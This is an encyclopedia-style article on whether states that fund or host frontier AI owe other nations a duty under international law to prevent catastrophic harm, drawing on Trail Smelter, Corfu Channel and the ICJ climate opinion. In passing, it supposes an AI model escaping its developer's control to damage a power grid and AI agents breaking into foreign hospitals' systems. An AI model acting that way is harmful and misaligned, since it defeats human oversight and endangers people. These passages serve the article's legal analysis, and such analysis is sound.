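# A state's responsibility to other nations for catastrophic risk from AI it funds

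## What governments pay for and who bears the risk

A state's responsibility for AI risk is what its government owes people in other countries when it supports building AI that could harm them. The subject draws on international law, which has dealt with smoke, radiation and other dangers that cross borders for most of a century. It also draws on debates in moral philosophy about how far a government may favour its own citizens and when anyone may put strangers in danger. The subject gained practical importance in the 2020s, when governments began buying from, lending to and investing in the companies that build the most capable AI systems. In May 2023 the heads of three of those companies, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war.

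*Frontier AI* means the most capable general-purpose AI models of the day, and the work of building them. The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office similarly describes frontier AI companies as those that "lead development of the most advanced AI models and technologies" (CDAO, 2025). A *catastrophic risk* is a chance, however small, of mass death or lasting collapse across many countries, with human extinction as the extreme case. Someone who thinks the chance is one in ten and someone who thinks it is one in a million can both use the term.

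A *funding state* supports frontier AI with contracts, grants, loans, subsidies, infrastructure or investment. A *host state* has a frontier developer working on its territory or under its jurisdiction. The United States is both, but a developer's funding can also come from outside its host state. MGX, an investment company backed by the government of Abu Dhabi, bought into OpenAI in 2024, which makes the United Arab Emirates a funding state for work done mostly in California. Britain hosts Google DeepMind's headquarters, while the money comes from an American parent company. The distinction matters because the law on cross-border harm developed around territory and control, and whether funding alone makes a state responsible is disputed.

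### The forms of support

The most direct way for a government to fund AI is to buy it. In July 2025 the US Defense Department's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) announced contracts with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each with a ceiling of $200 million, to develop "agentic" tools, in which a model carries out a chain of steps by itself. The ceiling is the most the department may spend, and it can commit far less. When OpenAI received its award, the department was committing about $2 million, one percent of the ceiling, according to Stocktwits' *Sam Altman's OpenAI Lands $200M Defense Department Contract*. The length of the deals is unclear. *Pentagon Awards Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI Contracts* (Bowden, 2025) reported two-year terms, but Stocktwits gave July 2026 as the estimated completion date for OpenAI's work.

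The contracts covered development as well as access. Biddle (2026), in *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*, drew on more than 400 pages of contract documents that The Intercept obtained through a freedom-of-information lawsuit. The four companies agreed to build prototypes for uses ranging from logistics to "warfighting", and every agreement provides for the company and the department to share information with each other. Those prototypes became the basis of tools that the military now runs on classified networks.

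On May 1, 2026 the department, by then calling itself the War Department, announced agreements with eight companies to run their AI on classified networks: SpaceX (which now owns xAI), OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. The War Department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* gives no sums, so outsiders cannot tell whether these deals are larger than those of 2025. In a letter to the defense secretary that July, US Senator Elizabeth Warren complained that Congress had received no meaningful details. Warren (2026) also asked why the department had chosen Reflection, which had not yet released a public model.

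Research grants pay for work that is not delivered to the state. Most go to universities, and developers tend to receive small sums. In 2024 the European Commission gave four start-ups a total of €1 million and eight million hours on European supercomputers for training language models. The computing time was probably worth more to them than the money.

With a loan or guarantee, the state takes over some of the risk that a borrower will default, and the borrower pays less interest than a private lender would charge. In June 2026 the Department of Energy (2026) made a conditional commitment of $17.5 billion to finance parts for ten large nuclear reactors. The department did not mention AI in its announcement, but Energy Secretary Chris Wright cited "tremendous interest" from data centre developers (McDermott and Daly, 2026, *Trump administration announces $17.5 billion in loans*, Associated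 Press). Two weeks later the department closed a loan of up to $3.26 billion to the grid company AEP Texas (Department of Energy, *Learn more about Loans*). *Trump finalizes $3 billion loan to upgrade Texas grid* (Patteson, 2026) links that loan, which should finance roughly 100 transmission projects, to the power demand of data centres.

Governments also provide land, electricity and computing directly. In July 2025 the US Department of Energy chose four of its sites for private companies to build AI data centres on. That month Britain opened Isambard-AI, a £225 million public supercomputer in Bristol. Since January 2025 the British government has also been designating "AI Growth Zones", where data centres get faster planning decisions and help with grid connections. In February 2025 the European Commission announced a plan to put €20 billion into a handful of very large computing sites,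 which it calls gigafactories, for training advanced models.

Equity makes the state a part-owner. Chinese state investors set up a national AI industry fund of about 60 billion yuan, roughly $8 billion, in January 2025. The US government took a stake of about ten percent in the chipmaker Intel that August. US government stakes in AI developers were still only under discussion in mid-2026. President Trump said in June that the government might take stakes in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, according to Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes* (2026). A month later, Moon's *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government* (2026) relayed a Financial Times report that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was floating a five percent share for US sovereign funds. In the version Tech Times described, OpenAI would donate its shares. This is hardly a subsidy,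 since money would flow to the state, but it would give the state a financial interest in the developer's growth, and the state would lose money if a regulator slowed that growth.

Sovereign wealth funds invest a state's savings for profit, often abroad. MGX, for example, bought shares in OpenAI, and the Qatar Investment Authority joined a $13 billion funding round for Anthropic in September 2025. Such a fund may own part of a developer while its home government has no power to inspect the laboratory or stop a training run.

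### How much the money matters

OpenAI ended November 2026 with annualised revenue of roughly $50 billion, according to anonymous sources in a Wall Street Journal report cited by Forlini (2026) in *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut*. One $200 million Pentagon ceiling is 0.4 percent of that, or about a day and a half of sales. This overstates the contract's share, because annualised revenue is a yearly rate and the ceiling is a one-time maximum. Spread over two years, the contract falls to 0.2 percent. Forlini also relayed a projection that the company would burn $45 billion in cash during 2026, and the full ceiling would cover less than two days of that. Private investors put in $110 billion, 550 times the ceiling, in a single round in February 2026 (Bloomberg Government, *OpenAI Defends Pentagon Deal, Claims Safety Exceeds Anthropic’s*).

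The Pentagon's 2025 award does not keep OpenAI in business, so threatening to cancel it would give the government little leverage over the company. Official orders to adopt AI have not always come with money either. Lackey (2026), in *The Pentagon's AI Strategy Has a Funding Problem*, pointed out that the White House issued two sweeping directives in June 2026 to speed up government use of AI, then sent Congress an $87.6 billion emergency budget request with no dedicated money for the software. Lackey's firm sells such software and has an interest in that funding, but readers can see the gap in the request itself.

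The 0.4 percent measures only one channel, though, and probably the smallest. The reactor commitment alone is nearly 90 times a single Pentagon ceiling. The Department of Energy's lending authority, which backs that commitment, is $147 billion, according to EFI Foundation's *The Clock Is Ticking on DOE's Loan Authority* (2026). Five percent of OpenAI, at its February 2026 valuation of $730 billion, would be worth $36.5 billion. These figures can't be added into a total, because a loan is repaid with interest, so the subsidy in it is much less than its face value, and the lending authority covers energy projects of every kind. The reactors will not produce power until the mid-2030s, too late for the models that companies are training now. Companies might also have built some of this without the state. Travis Fisher of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, told McDermott and Daly that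 government should stand back and let companies build whatever plants pass the market test.

A state can help an AI developer without giving it money, by granting permissions. A developer needs building permits and a grid connection, and a data centre outside the United States often needs an American export licence for its chips. A state that grants these quickly may help a developer more than one that gives it money.

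Governments can also signal to investors that they support a project. In January 2025, Altman stood beside Trump at the White House to promote Stargate, a proposed $500 billion programme of data centres to be funded by private backers and MGX. Quartz's *OpenAI just got a $200 million U.S. defense contract* counted the appearance among Altman's inroads in Washington. An investor who watched the event could reasonably conclude that the US government wanted the data centres built and was unlikely to block them. The War Department has since expressed this support in writing, stating that American leadership in AI "depends on a thriving domestic ecosystem of capable model developers".

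Anthropic's dispute with the US government in 2026 came close to testing how much official favour matters to an AI developer. The company wanted contract terms that would keep its models out of mass surveillance of US citizens and fully autonomous lethal weapons. The Pentagon refused and labelled the company a supply chain risk, and Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using it. By September, while the two sides fought in court, about 90 percent of the military's classified work had moved to other suppliers, an official told Vincent (2026) in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*. This does not seem to have deterred investors much. Anthropic went public in November, and Forlini found its shares trading 45 percent above the offer price in early December. An established developer can evidently survive official hostility and the loss of federal custom, at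 least during a boom. No government has yet tried the harder test of withholding power lines and permits.

### Who is exposed

If a catastrophe from an American AI model struck every country in proportion to its population, about 96 percent of the people affected would live outside the United States. Most of the world's nearly 200 states neither fund nor host a frontier developer. Their citizens cannot vote for the governments that do, and their regulators have no power to inspect those developers' laboratories.

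Suppose, for illustration, that a project has a one in 10,000 chance of killing a tenth of humanity. With 8.2 billion people alive, the expected toll (the number of deaths multiplied by the chance that they happen) is 82,000, of whom about 3,300 are American. A US government that counted only its own citizens would still have a serious reason for caution, but it would leave more than 78,000 expected deaths out of its assessment of the project's risk.

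A catastrophe would not harm every country equally. A country with few hospitals would probably suffer more from an engineered disease, while one whose economy depends little on computers might withstand a cyberattack better than the funding state. People abroad also benefit from AI services and may one day benefit from drugs developed with AI. But the contracts, tax revenue, military advantage and any equity stake go to the few states that fund or host AI development, while other countries share the danger.

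### Breach, payment and moral wrong

People who call a government "responsible" for AI risk may be asking any of three questions. One is whether the state broke international law. Lawyers call this an *internationally wrongful act*, meaning conduct attributable to a state that breaches one of its international obligations. The state must then stop the act and repair the harm it has caused.

A state can have a duty to pay for harm even when nobody broke a rule, which is called *liability without fault*. Many countries apply this principle at home to nuclear power, where the operator of a plant pays for an accident even if it took every precaution. Liability without fault is rare between states and rests mostly on particular treaties.

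The remaining question is whether the state acted immorally, which does not depend on any treaty or court. Governments wronged foreigners long before international law forbade it, and a government today can follow every rule that binds it and still treat people abroad as though they did not matter.

Whether a state broke the law, whether it owes compensation and whether it acted wrongly are separate questions, and the answers can differ within a single case. For example, a government might lend money for a data centre where a company trains a model that later brings down hospital systems in a neighbouring country. If the government had insisted on every test that experts recommended, it would have a good defence to the charge that it broke a duty of care. It would still owe compensation if it had signed a treaty that makes the backers of such projects pay, and many people would say that it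 owes something even without a treaty, because it profited from a project that harmed its neighbour. If the government had instead buried a warning from its own scientists, but by luck the model never harmed anyone, there would be no damage to pay for. Whether the state broke the law would depend on the rule, since a duty to prevent harm may be breached only if harm occurs, while a duty to warn the neighbours can be breached without it. The moral complaint would be almost as strong as if the model had caused harm, because officials knew of a danger to people in another country and hid it from them.

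## The duty not to harm other countries, and whether it covers AI

Under the *no-harm principle*, a state must prevent activities under its jurisdiction or control from causing significant harm to other states. The principle is part of *customary international law*, which binds states without a treaty because they generally follow it and accept it as law. No international court has yet applied the principle to AI. Lawyers who believe it applies rely on a small number of cases, mostly about pollution, the first of which concerned a lead and zinc smelter in Canada.

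### The Trail smelter

The smelter opened in 1896 near Trail, British Columbia, about seven miles from the US border. The Consolidated Mining and Smelting Company took it over in 1906 and built it into one of the largest on the continent. By 1930, with two new chimneys 409 feet high, it was releasing 300 to 350 tons of sulphur a day. The fumes drifted down the Columbia River valley into Washington State, where they damaged crops and killed trees. A farmer named J. H. Stroh made the first formal complaint in 1926, according to UNRIAA's *Trail smelter case* (1941), the United Nations text of the decisions that settled the dispute. The company investigated, concluded that its fumes were doing harm and paid some farmers. The payments ended in 1928, around the time local people formed an association whose members could not settle without its board's consent.

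By then the dispute had reached the two governments. A joint commission on boundary questions assessed the damage through 1931 at $350,000. The company built plants to capture sulphur, and emissions fell, partly because of the Depression. Then they rose again, and in 1933 the US government complained that the damage was continuing. In a convention of April 1935, Canada agreed to pay the $350,000, and both countries agreed to let three arbitrators, a Canadian, an American and a Belgian, decide what was owed for later damage and how the smelter should operate.

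The arbitrators toured the valley in 1937. The following year they awarded a further $78,000 for damage to farmland, grazing land and timber since 1932. They gave nothing to local businesses whose customers had become poorer, a loss they considered too remote. They wanted better evidence before deciding the smelter's future, so they ordered a trial period in which scientists tracked the gas with balloons, aircraft and automatic recorders. Their final decision, in March 1941, made the case famous by holding that no state has the right to use its territory, or let anyone else use it, in a way that causes injury by fumes in another state. The rule applied only if the case was "of serious consequence" and there was "clear and convincing evidence" of the injury.

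The arbitrators then set hourly limits on the smelter's sulphur emissions, which varied with the season, the wind and how well the air was mixing. If a recorder between the plant and the border showed 0.3 parts per million of sulphur dioxide for 40 minutes in the growing season, and the wind was unfavourable, the smelter had to cut its emissions by four tons of sulphur an hour or, if the air was too still to disperse the gas, shut down until the readings dropped. Investigators from either government could inspect the plant, whereas foreign officials have no comparable right to inspect a frontier AI laboratory. If the fumes did damage, compensation was due even when the smelter had kept to every limit, once the two governments had agreed how to handle claims.

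Lawyers often cite the award, but it is a weaker precedent than this suggests. Canada had accepted responsibility for the damage in the convention and never disputed the no-harm rule, so the arbitrators did not have to decide whether the rule binds a state that rejects it. McIntyre (2020), in *The current state of development of the no significant harm principle*, adds that they had little need to work out what precautions the rule requires. The arbitrators knew of no earlier international ruling on air pollution and relied on the US Supreme Court's decisions in disputes between American states, as the convention allowed. However, they held that Canada had a duty to control the smelter "apart from the undertakings in the Convention". McIntyre finds that courts and arbitrators have consistently supported the rule since.

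Two of the older cases they drew on have different implications for AI. The demand for clear and convincing evidence came from a suit in which New York tried to stop New Jersey from discharging sewage into New York Bay. New York lost because equally reliable experts disagreed about whether the treated water would be foul. Experts are similarly divided about catastrophic risk from AI, so a government that asked a tribunal to stop a neighbour's AI project under this standard would probably lose too. In the other case, the Swiss canton of Solothurn sued the canton of Aargau over the danger that a shooting range posed to its territory, and the federal court halted the shooting. The court later let Aargau resume once it had improved the range, and held that Solothurn could not demand the removal of every danger. By analogy, a country could object to the risk from a foreign AI project without waiting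 for an accident, but it could not insist on zero risk.

### From fumes to the climate

In October 1946 two British destroyers struck mines in Albanian waters near the Greek island of Corfu, and more than 40 sailors died. Although nobody proved who had laid the mines, the International Court of Justice, the UN's court for disputes between states, held Albania responsible in the *Corfu Channel case* (1949) because it must have known of the minefield and had warned nobody. The court accepted indirect evidence of what Albania knew, since a state that controls its territory also controls most of the proof. According to IILJ's *Summary of and extract from Corfu Channel Case United Kingdom v. Albania* (2016), the court based the duty to warn on "elementary considerations of humanity", on freedom of navigation, and on a state's duty not to knowingly let anyone use its territory to violate other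 states' rights. The judgment applied the rule to harm other than smoke. A government that learns that a model on its territory is about to cause harm abroad, and stays silent, is in much the same position as Albania.

At a UN conference in Stockholm in 1972, states adopted Principle 21, under which they have the right to exploit their own resources but must ensure that activities within their "jurisdiction or control" do not damage the environment of other states or of areas that belong to no state, such as the high seas. The word "control" extended the duty to activities outside a state's territory, such as those on its ships. The declaration was not a treaty, however, and lawyers were unsure how much it had changed. According to notes for a 1975 moot court case, which the International Law Students Association (ILSA) keeps online, counsel would be "hard pressed" to show any generally accepted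 norm against cross-border pollution.

The International Court of Justice removed most of that doubt in 1996, when it answered a question from the UN General Assembly about whether the threat or use of nuclear weapons could ever be lawful. The Court stated that the duty to respect the environment of other states "is now part of the corpus of international law relating to the environment". It now regarded the duty, previously set out in a declaration, as binding custom. In 2010, in a dispute between Argentina and Uruguay over pulp mills, the Court traced this duty back to the Corfu Channel case.

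The largest extension came in July 2025, when the International Court of Justice unanimously held in its advisory opinion *Obligations of States in respect of Climate Change* (2025) that the duty also applies to "global environmental concerns". The judges rejected some governments' argument that the duty covers only direct cross-border harm, such as one factory poisoning one river, and not climate change, whose causes are spread across the world and build up over time. Foster, of the University of Auckland, points out that even an activity that is insignificant in isolation can now trigger the duty.

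That helps the case for AI, because an AI catastrophe would probably involve several actors and countries. It might come from a model that drew on several companies' research and ran on computers in dozens of countries. The Court also held that every state has a legal interest in the duty to protect the climate, so a state can complain even if it has not suffered damage itself. Eric Talbot Jensen, a law professor, notes in the Lieber Institute's *The ICJ Advisory Opinion on Climate Change and Cyber Operations* (2026) that the judges limited this point to shared environments such as the atmosphere and the high seas. He also notes that an advisory opinion is not binding, though it carries considerable persuasive weight.

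### The argument for AI

The argument for extending the duty to AI starts from customary international law, under which states have a general duty to prevent significant harm to one another. The duty covers activities under their jurisdiction or control, including those of private companies. An AI catastrophe that killed people in many countries would be significant transboundary harm, meaning harm in one state that originates in another. On this argument, a state with a frontier developer under its jurisdiction or control must therefore take reasonable care to prevent such a catastrophe. The conclusion follows from the premises, so the dispute is about whether the premises are true.

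*'Handle with Care'* (Coco and Dias, 2024) is one of the fullest versions of this argument. Coco and Dias drafted the chapter in 2021, before the current generation of models, and their examples are facial recognition, disinformation and autonomous weapons. They distinguish two rules that lawyers often treat as one. A state breaches the Corfu Channel rule if it knew, or should have known, that someone was using its territory for acts that violate another state's rights. The no-harm principle can apply even when an activity is lawful and violates no rights. A risk of significant harm is enough to trigger it, even if the government has not noticed the risk.

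Training a frontier model is lawful almost everywhere and does not in itself violate another state's rights, so the argument that the duty covers AI depends mostly on the no-harm principle. The Corfu Channel rule applies to a narrower set of cases, such as when a government discovers that a company's AI agents are breaking into foreign hospitals' computer systems and does nothing.

There is little room to dispute that a catastrophe would be harmful enough for the duty to apply. Coco and Dias draw on the International Law Commission, the UN body of experts that drafts statements of international law. The Commission describes "significant" harm as more than detectable but not necessarily serious. It also included activities with a "low probability of causing disastrous harm", which is close to the definition of a catastrophic risk.

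Timing is a bigger problem, because Coco and Dias hold that a state breaches the no-harm principle only after harm has occurred and the state has failed to compensate the victim. On this reading, a government could neglect a dangerous AI project for years without anyone having a claim against it, and after human extinction nobody would be left to bring one. The duty would still exist beforehand, but no court could enforce it. The Swiss shooting range case suggests that courts can act earlier, as does the climate opinion, in which the Court listed risk assessment, notification and consultation among the steps a careful state takes. A neighbouring state can object to the lack of an assessment before any harm occurs.

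### Who has jurisdiction or control

A host state has ordinary jurisdiction over an AI developer. The Trail smelter was also privately owned, and Canada was still held responsible for the harm it caused. Frontier developers have offices, employees and data centres, so a government that can license a power station can license them too. Luo (2026) proposes that states meet their duty by regulating the companies that sell computing power, because these companies can identify customers, keep records and cut off access. The state would be using them to exercise control it already has, and Luo does not claim that the companies themselves have duties under international law.

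A state has less control over a model once it leaves the laboratory. If a company publishes the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained system), anyone abroad can download them and the host state cannot retrieve them. The host state must therefore do most of what it can before release. After that, each country where someone runs a copy has jurisdiction over that use, and governments that had no part in building the model also have the duty.

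The duty is harder to apply to a state that funds AI development but does not host it. The United Arab Emirates has no jurisdiction over OpenAI's laboratory, and MGX's minority stake gives it little control. The Court did count fossil fuel subsidies among the conduct that may breach a state's climate duties, but it was referring to a state's support for activity under its own jurisdiction. The United States cannot use lack of jurisdiction or control as a defence, because it hosts developers as well as funding them.

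### Whether the rule stops at the environment

Since 1996 the Court's statements of the duty to prevent cross-border harm have mostly concerned the environment. A sceptic can accept all of them and still deny that the duty covers AI. Customary law comes from what states do and accept, often in one field at a time, and states have never accepted this duty for software in general. Some scholars argue more broadly that due diligence is a standard of care that belongs to particular rules, and that it cannot create obligations in a field where states have agreed to none.

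The duty's history supports the wider view. The Court derived the environmental duty from the case about Albania's minefield, which had nothing to do with ecology. McIntyre traces the principle to the late nineteenth century, when states accepted a duty to take reasonable steps to protect foreigners on their territory from private violence. Coco and Dias add early disputes over weapons and hostile propaganda, and a 1936 treaty that made states responsible for keeping radio broadcasts from inciting war abroad. They also quote Robert Quentin-Baxter, who led the International Law Commission's early work on the subject and wrote in 1983 that there had never been an intention to limit it to ecological questions.

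This evidence shows that states have long owed each other some general duty of protection. It is less clear whether that duty has all the features the argument for AI needs. The Corfu Channel rule is broad, but it depends on a state's knowledge and on a violation of another state's rights. The version that applies to a mere risk from lawful activity developed largely in environmental law. Anyone arguing that the duty covers AI has to combine the breadth of the Corfu Channel rule with environmental law's coverage of risk, and no court has yet approved that combination outside environmental cases.

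Some AI catastrophes would count as environmental harm anyway. In 1996 the Court described the environment as "the living space, the quality of life and the very health of human beings". An engineered disease that spread through people and livestock fits that description fairly easily.

### Harm that travels through software

The International Law Commission set out the duty of prevention in draft articles in 2001. They cover lawful activities that risk significant transboundary harm "through their physical consequences". A developer's lawyer could argue that this excludes software because it emits nothing physical.

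According to its commentary, the Commission added the phrase to keep the subject manageable by leaving out harm from monetary and economic policies, such as a rise in interest rates that causes a slump in a neighboring country. Most of the harms people fear from frontier AI are physical. Someone who dies from an engineered virus, or in a hospital that has lost power, has suffered a physical consequence, even if much of the chain of events took place in software. A financial crash set off by AI trading agents would be harder to bring under the duty, even if it ruined more people than an explosion would.

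Another passage of the commentary is less helpful to the argument because it requires the harm to arise from the physical nature of the activity. In its example of a weapons stockpile, the danger of an accidental explosion counts, but the possibility that someone will later use the weapons in a war does not. A model that escapes its developer's control and damages a power grid is something like the exploding stockpile, while a terrorist's use of a model to design a virus is more like the use of the stored weapons in a war. Even the first comparison is open to challenge, because a model, unlike explosives, is dangerous for what it computes rather than for its physical properties.

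Coco and Dias answer that the Commission limited its project for practical reasons, and that the underlying customary law is wider. They point to practice in which states or judges recognised less tangible harm, including anxiety about possible nuclear damage, the cost of relocating a population and lost revenue. The nuclear example supports a wider idea of harm better than a wider idea of causes, because nuclear damage is a physical danger. But Coco and Dias are right that the draft articles are not a treaty, so their wording would not prevent the duty from covering AI if states came to treat it as covered.

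### What states accept in cyberspace

The debate over computer attacks gives the best indication of how states view the duty outside environmental law. In 2015 a UN group of government experts agreed on a voluntary norm that states "should not knowingly allow their territory to be used" for internationally wrongful acts by computer. Whether this is also a legal obligation is a main point of contention, according to the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR, 2023).

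Governments have since published their positions. Switzerland treats due diligence as customary international law that applies in cyberspace. Costa Rica, the Czech Republic, Estonia, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Poland and Sweden also regard the duty as binding, and Australia took a similar view in 2020. *Due diligence*, a page kept by the CCDCOE, a NATO-accredited cyber defence centre in Estonia, lists Canada, Israel, New Zealand and the United Kingdom as states that have described it as a voluntary, non-binding norm. The United States, where most frontier AI developers work, is in neither group, and the United Kingdom, which also hosts some, does not accept the duty as binding.

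Even lawyers who accept that the duty applies in cyberspace tend to define it narrowly. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, a guide to how international law applies to cyber operations, finds no duty to prevent attacks or monitor networks. It says a state has to act only when it knows, or should have known, of an operation and the harm is grave. Jensen wants to keep the duty narrow. He warns that applying the climate opinion to cyberspace would require governments to watch private networks far more closely, which would harm human rights, and that states with little technical capacity would struggle to comply.

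If the same limits applied to AI, a host state would owe its neighbours almost nothing until it knew, or should have known, that an attack was under way, and by then it might be too late to stop a fast-moving catastrophe. But governments' reasons for keeping the cyber duty narrow do not apply very well to AI. Opponents of a binding duty point out that environmental law usually deals with activities a state already oversees, such as a power plant, whereas cyberspace is mostly private and hard to supervise. A hacker can pass through a country's networks in seconds without any official noticing. Training a frontier model is easier to supervise, and in that respect closer to running the smelter, because a well-known company does it over months in buildings that can use as much electricity as a city.

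*Cyber Due Diligence*, an earlier article by Coco and de Souza Dias, argues that states have duties in cyberspace even without a special cyber rule, because a patchwork of existing duties applies whatever the technology. This seems right, but the patchwork has gaps, and the published positions show that several governments with advanced technology industries prefer to leave them open. Their resistance matters most for a duty to prevent misuse, such as an attack that someone launches with an AI agent, because such an attack is a cyber operation, and less for a duty to prevent laboratory accidents.

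### What a government can be expected to foresee

Coco and Dias argue that the unpredictability of AI makes a state's duty heavier. AI systems are well known to fail in situations their training did not cover. So if a government lets companies use facial recognition abroad on ethnic groups the software was not trained to recognise, it should know that harm could follow. For the most dangerous uses, such as AI that controls systems in a nuclear plant, even a slight chance of error calls for the utmost care.

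Dias was more cautious in a later article about AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. *Governing AI Agents Globally*, published in Just Security, says that international law "arguably" requires states to take care when they allow agents to be developed on their territory. It also concedes that an agent's actions are not directly attributable to a state, and that states are usually responsible for harm they could foresee, which may exclude what an unpredictable agent does. The earlier work had used the technology's unpredictability to support the duty.

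A duty to prevent foreseeable harm can cover AI that behaves unpredictably if the law requires a state to foresee only the kind of harm, not the exact event. Nobody at the Trail smelter could have predicted which field the gas would damage on a given morning, but sulphur dioxide was known to harm crops. Similarly, a government may not be able to predict what a model will do next and still know that models of that type can find weaknesses in computer systems or help someone make a pathogen.

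Warnings from inside the AI industry make it harder for a state to claim it did not know of the risk. Koh and Walton (2026), in *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders' Wakeup Call*, treat the warnings of technology company leaders as a reason for urgent international legal efforts to regulate AI. Harold Koh, a former legal adviser to the US State Department, helped to found the Oxford Process, a group of international lawyers that has issued statements on how the law protects hospitals, elections and infrastructure from cyber operations. More than 100 leaders in the field signed each statement, and the group plans to take up AI, according to Harvard Law School's *Protecting human rights in the age of AI*. Such statements can persuade governments, but only states can make customary international law.

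A general warning is also weaker evidence than a known minefield. The company heads who signed the 2023 statement on extinction did not say which AI system would cause it or how. In its climate opinion, the Court called the risk to the climate "indisputably established", and it could rely on decades of reports from the UN's climate panel. Nothing comparable exists for catastrophic risk from AI, though the UN has created a scientific panel of 40 experts to assess AI's risks and opportunities. If that panel agreed that some kinds of frontier AI development carry a real chance of catastrophe, a host state would find it much harder to argue that it could not have known.

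## How much care the duty of due diligence demands

When a state has a duty to prevent harm abroad, the standard is *due diligence*, which means the state must use the means reasonably available to it but need not guarantee that no harm occurs. How much it must do depends on the danger, what the government knows and what it can do, so the same duty may require one official's attention in one country and a new regulatory agency in another.

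### Conduct and result

An *obligation of result* requires a state to bring something about, while an *obligation of conduct* requires it to make a proper effort. The Paris Agreement on climate change contains both. Every party must prepare and submit a national climate pledge, and a government that submits nothing breaks the treaty regardless of how hard it tried. Each party must also pursue measures at home to meet its pledge. The International Court of Justice treated this second duty as an obligation of conduct in its 2025 climate opinion, so a government that makes its best efforts and still misses the target has complied. Those efforts must include laws, administrative procedures, enforcement and enough vigilance to make the system work, so good intentions alone are not enough.

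The duty to prevent transboundary harm is also an obligation of conduct. A host state that supervised its AI developers closely would not break the duty if a catastrophe happened that no competent regulator could have stopped. By contrast, in 1986 a fire at a Sandoz chemical warehouse near Basel poisoned the Rhine. According to the International Law Commission's *Draft articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities, with commentaries* (2001), the Swiss government acknowledged a lack of due diligence because it had not regulated its pharmaceutical industry adequately.

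A state may breach an obligation of conduct even if no harm follows. Coco and Dias argued that a state breaches the no-harm principle only once harm occurs, and Besson (2023), in *Due Diligence in International Law*, found that certain duties of prevention do work this way. The climate opinion has since weakened that position. Jutta Brunnée, a law professor in Toronto, explains in Völkerrechtsblog's *The Advisory Opinion on Obligations of States in Respect of Climate Change* (2025) that a claimant now has to prove harm only if it wants compensation. A state that wants its neighbour to start taking care can complain of the carelessness alone. The Court was discussing the climate, but its reasoning does not depend on greenhouse gases.

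### What raises or lowers the standard

Every state owes some care. Besson calls this minimum the standard of "good government", which requires a state to have laws and an administration that can monitor dangerous activities. A state cannot plead that its own laws are too weak. In 1872 arbitrators ruled on Britain's failure to stop a private shipyard from building the *Alabama*, which the Confederacy used against American shipping in the Civil War. Britain argued that due diligence meant the care governments ordinarily take in their domestic affairs. The arbitrators objected that this overlooked a state's obligation to amend inadequate laws. They leaned towards the American definition, a diligence "proportioned to the magnitude of the subject". By the same reasoning, the US government could not now defend itself by saying that Congress had never given any agency the power to inspect AI laboratories.

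Above that minimum, Besson identifies six factors that affect how much care is required: the state's knowledge of the risk, its capacity to act, its control over the source, the probability of harm, the severity of harm and the vulnerability of the people exposed. Knowledge and capacity matter most, because the duty does not arise without them. Knowledge includes what a government should have known, so ignoring warnings does not excuse it.

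Rich states owe more care because they have more capacity to prevent harm. The International Law Commission expects more care from a state with a well-developed economy and sophisticated institutions. The United States, China and Britain can hire specialists to test models, while a small country that has just let a foreign company build its first data centre may have nobody who can. The International Court of Justice accepted that a state without the resources to obtain scientific information, or to act on it, may not be at fault for failing to prevent harm, but warned that limited means do not justify undue delay or a general exemption.

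According to Besson, control can be physical, technical, judicial or economic. Economic control is relevant to a state that funds a foreign developer, although courts expect less care when a state exercises control outside its territory. Vulnerability has mattered mainly in human rights cases, where judges have demanded more protection for groups such as children. In an AI catastrophe, it might matter for countries whose hospitals could not cope with an engineered disease.

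The duty also has an upper limit, because the burden on the state must not be disproportionate. One old arbitral award held that "the State is no insurer of lives". A government has to consider its other legal duties as well as money. It could probably prevent some misuse of AI by reading every conversation its citizens have with a chatbot, but that would violate their privacy. Besson opposes settling such conflicts with a simple cost-benefit calculation, because due diligence rests on the equality of states and their peoples. If that is right, a government cannot excuse a danger to its neighbours merely by showing that its own economy would gain more than they would lose.

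### Low probability, disastrous harm

In its climate opinion, the International Court of Justice held that whether an activity creates a risk of significant harm depends on how likely the harm is and how bad it would be, and that the required care increases with both. For the climate, the judges called the standard "stringent". A government preparing its climate pledge, for example, must do its utmost and make the pledge as ambitious as it can. It has some choice of method, but it may not settle for an easy target that it is sure to meet.

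The Court based this strictness mainly on the seriousness of the threat and the strength of the science. The threat from frontier AI is at most as serious as that from climate change. Maljean-Dubois (2021), in *The No-Harm Principle as the Foundation of International Climate Law*, quotes the legal scholar Benoît Mayer's argument that the reasons for preventing local cross-border damage apply even more strongly where the survival of civilisation is at stake. But there is no scientific agreement about AI comparable to that on warming. A court could still demand a great deal of care because of the severity alone, but it could not simply apply the "stringent" standard from climate law to AI.

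The International Law Commission had already extended the duty to unlikely disasters in 2001. Its definition of risk is based on the combined effect of probability and magnitude, and ranges from a high probability of significant transboundary harm to a low probability of disastrous harm. It excludes activities with a very low probability of causing harm that is significant but not disastrous.

Suppose an AI project has a 0.1 percent chance of killing a tenth of humanity, an expected toll of 820,000 deaths. Hardly anyone would deny that a factory with a 50 percent chance of fatally poisoning 100 people across the border creates a high probability of significant harm. Yet the factory's expected toll is 50 deaths, and the AI project's is more than 16,000 times as high.

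The Commission set no figure for "low". It described an ultrahazardous activity as one whose danger "is rarely expected to materialize" but could be grave if it did, and mentioned the nuclear field as an example. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's benchmark for serious damage to a reactor core is one chance in 10,000 for each year a reactor runs, and most such accidents would not hurt anyone in another country. A definition that covers nuclear power can hardly exclude a 0.1 percent chance of catastrophe as too small, although the comparison is rough because the reactor figure covers one year of one reactor and the 0.1 percent covers a whole AI project.

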